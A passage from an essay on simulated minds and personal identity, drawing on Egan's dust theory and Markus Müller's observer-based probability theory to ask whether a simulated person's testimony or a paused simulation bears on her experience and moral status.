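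Both chances are 1, so the fraction is 1 and her words don't change the odds. Her private thoughts wouldn't help either. If a thought is a state of her simulated brain, the program fixes it too, and if it is something more, the engineers can't observe it. Egan agrees that Durham's experiments "prove nothing", because the Copy's final state was a foregone conclusion.

The same calculation shows that a sceptic can't use Mara's words as evidence against her either. But what she says fails as evidence only when the hypotheses being tested agree about everything that produces her words. If engineers damaged a simulated nerve and Mara said that her hand had gone numb, they would learn something about how her brain worked.

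The conclusion that slowing or pausing the simulation leaves Mara's experience unchanged requires a further premise. This could be the functionalist's premise that experience depends only on causal organisation, or the illusionist's premise that there is nothing to an experience beyond how the subject represents it and what effects it has. Either would be enough, but Mara's testimony supports neither.

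### Dust

The Copy draws a more radical conclusion from Durham's trials. If his moments can occur in any order and any place, perhaps nobody needs to calculate them. Dust scattered across the universe might already contain all his states, given some way of reading it, and his mind would then assemble itself from the dust. This idea needs a reading chosen to fit, like the one Putnam used for his rock. *Dust*, a web page by a reader who rejects the theory, objects that finding such a reading takes as much calculation as the dust was supposed to save.

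Egan says he doesn't take the dust theory very seriously, though he hasn't heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. Some readers objected that one state must really cause the next. He replied that the whole point of the theory is that causation is nothing more than correlation between states. The two-bit machine suggests an answer to him, because its ordinary and scrambled runs contain the same states and differ only when someone interferes. A single scattering of dust provides one run and no facts about what would have happened if someone had interfered.

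Egan himself doubts the dust theory because the world is much more orderly than it needs to be for observers to persist. Suppose that 33 yes-or-no facts about Mara's surroundings could go either way in the next moment without ending her existence. The dust would contain all 2³³ combinations, about 8.6 billion, and perhaps only one would follow the physics of rain. If every combination were equally real, she should expect chaos.

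A LessWrong discussion, *getting over dust theory*, asks whether the anthropic principle can answer this. According to the principle, observers can only find themselves in conditions that allow observers. This doesn't help, because Egan was already counting only arrangements that contain observers. One participant suggests that lawful arrangements might contain more observers, which would help if it were true. Another ignores the theory because nobody can interact with a mind scattered across space and time. That is a sensible reason not to worry about such minds, but it doesn't show that none exist.

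### Müller's two probabilities

Egan's objection relies on counting every arrangement equally. *Law without law* (2017), by the physicist Markus Müller, considers a man on a planet in a vast universe where chance fluctuations produce 10⁹⁰ brief copies of his brain, each about to experience chaos. If each copy counted equally, the man should expect chaos next, but Müller argues that the number of copies is irrelevant.

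His theory starts from an observer's state, a string of 0s and 1s that records everything the observer remembers and currently perceives, consciously or not. It doesn't assume an external world. He postulates that the chance of each possible next state depends only on the present state and is higher when simple rules lead from one to the other. He means these to be real chances, not the observer's beliefs. For example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of falling, even if it is too simple to expect anything.

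A simulated observer then has two sets of probabilities, one for what people watching the simulation will see happen to her and one for what will happen next from her own perspective. To see how they can differ, suppose, as a simplification, that only two laws could govern Mara's record. The storm law takes 20 bits to state and predicts every new bit correctly. The coin law takes 10 bits and treats each new bit as a coin toss. A law's starting weight is halved for every bit it takes to state, so the storm law starts at 2⁻²⁰ and the coin law at 2⁻¹⁰. The coin law then loses half its weight with every bit that arrives, because it gave that bit only an even chance.

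| Bits in Mara's record | Chance that watchers see the storm's next bit | Chance that Mara receives it, from her own perspective |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 52% |
| 10 | 100% | 75% |
| 20 | 100% | 99.95% |

Müller's own formula includes infinitely many laws, but it behaves in a similar way. He proves that the two sets of probabilities converge as the record grows, provided that the observer never forgets anything and never stops receiving new bits. While the record is much simpler than the laws of the simulated world, the probabilities can differ greatly, and in that case he calls the simulated figure a *probabilistic zombie*. The figure's states still correspond to some observer's perspective, so it isn't an empty shell. But the observer whom the watchers thought they were following has probably gone on to experience something else.

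Müller thinks that starting a simulation doesn't bring an observer into existence and that stopping it doesn't kill one, because observer states are abstract and nobody can create or destroy them. On his view, running a simulation matters morally only if it changes the observer's own chances of suffering. He argues that running a *closed* simulation, one that takes in nothing from outside after it starts except perhaps random bits, doesn't change them. At first the simulated person is a zombie, in that her own chances don't match what the watchers see. Later they do match, but they would be the same if nobody had run the program, since they follow from a mathematical fact about it. Tormenting Mara in a closed simulation would therefore, on his view, be no worse than watching a documentary about a war.

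In an *open* simulation, the engineers talk to Mara or adjust her weather as she goes along. Their world then becomes part of the simplest explanation of her record. Their choices change what she is likely to experience next, so being cruel to her would really hurt her. Müller advises people not to talk to their simulations, or to be kind if they do.

The theory supports the idea that hardware reports reveal little, since pausing the machine or replacing it with a clerk would not change Mara's own chances. But we can't use it to determine whether she feels the rain. Müller says that he makes no claim about consciousness, and that observing or questioning a simulated mind can't settle whether it has an inner life like ours. He assigns an observer state to every finite string of bits, so he doesn't need to ask whether the host machine has the right organisation.

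Müller hopes that success in physics will give people reason to trust what his theory implies about stranger cases. The theory implies that observers will seem to live in a world with simple laws, as we do. But the ordinary assumption that such a world exists implies this too, without the same consequences for simulated people. An engineer who relied on Müller's postulate to justify tormenting a closed Mara would risk making her suffer on the basis of a theory that doesn't yet have enough support to be trusted.
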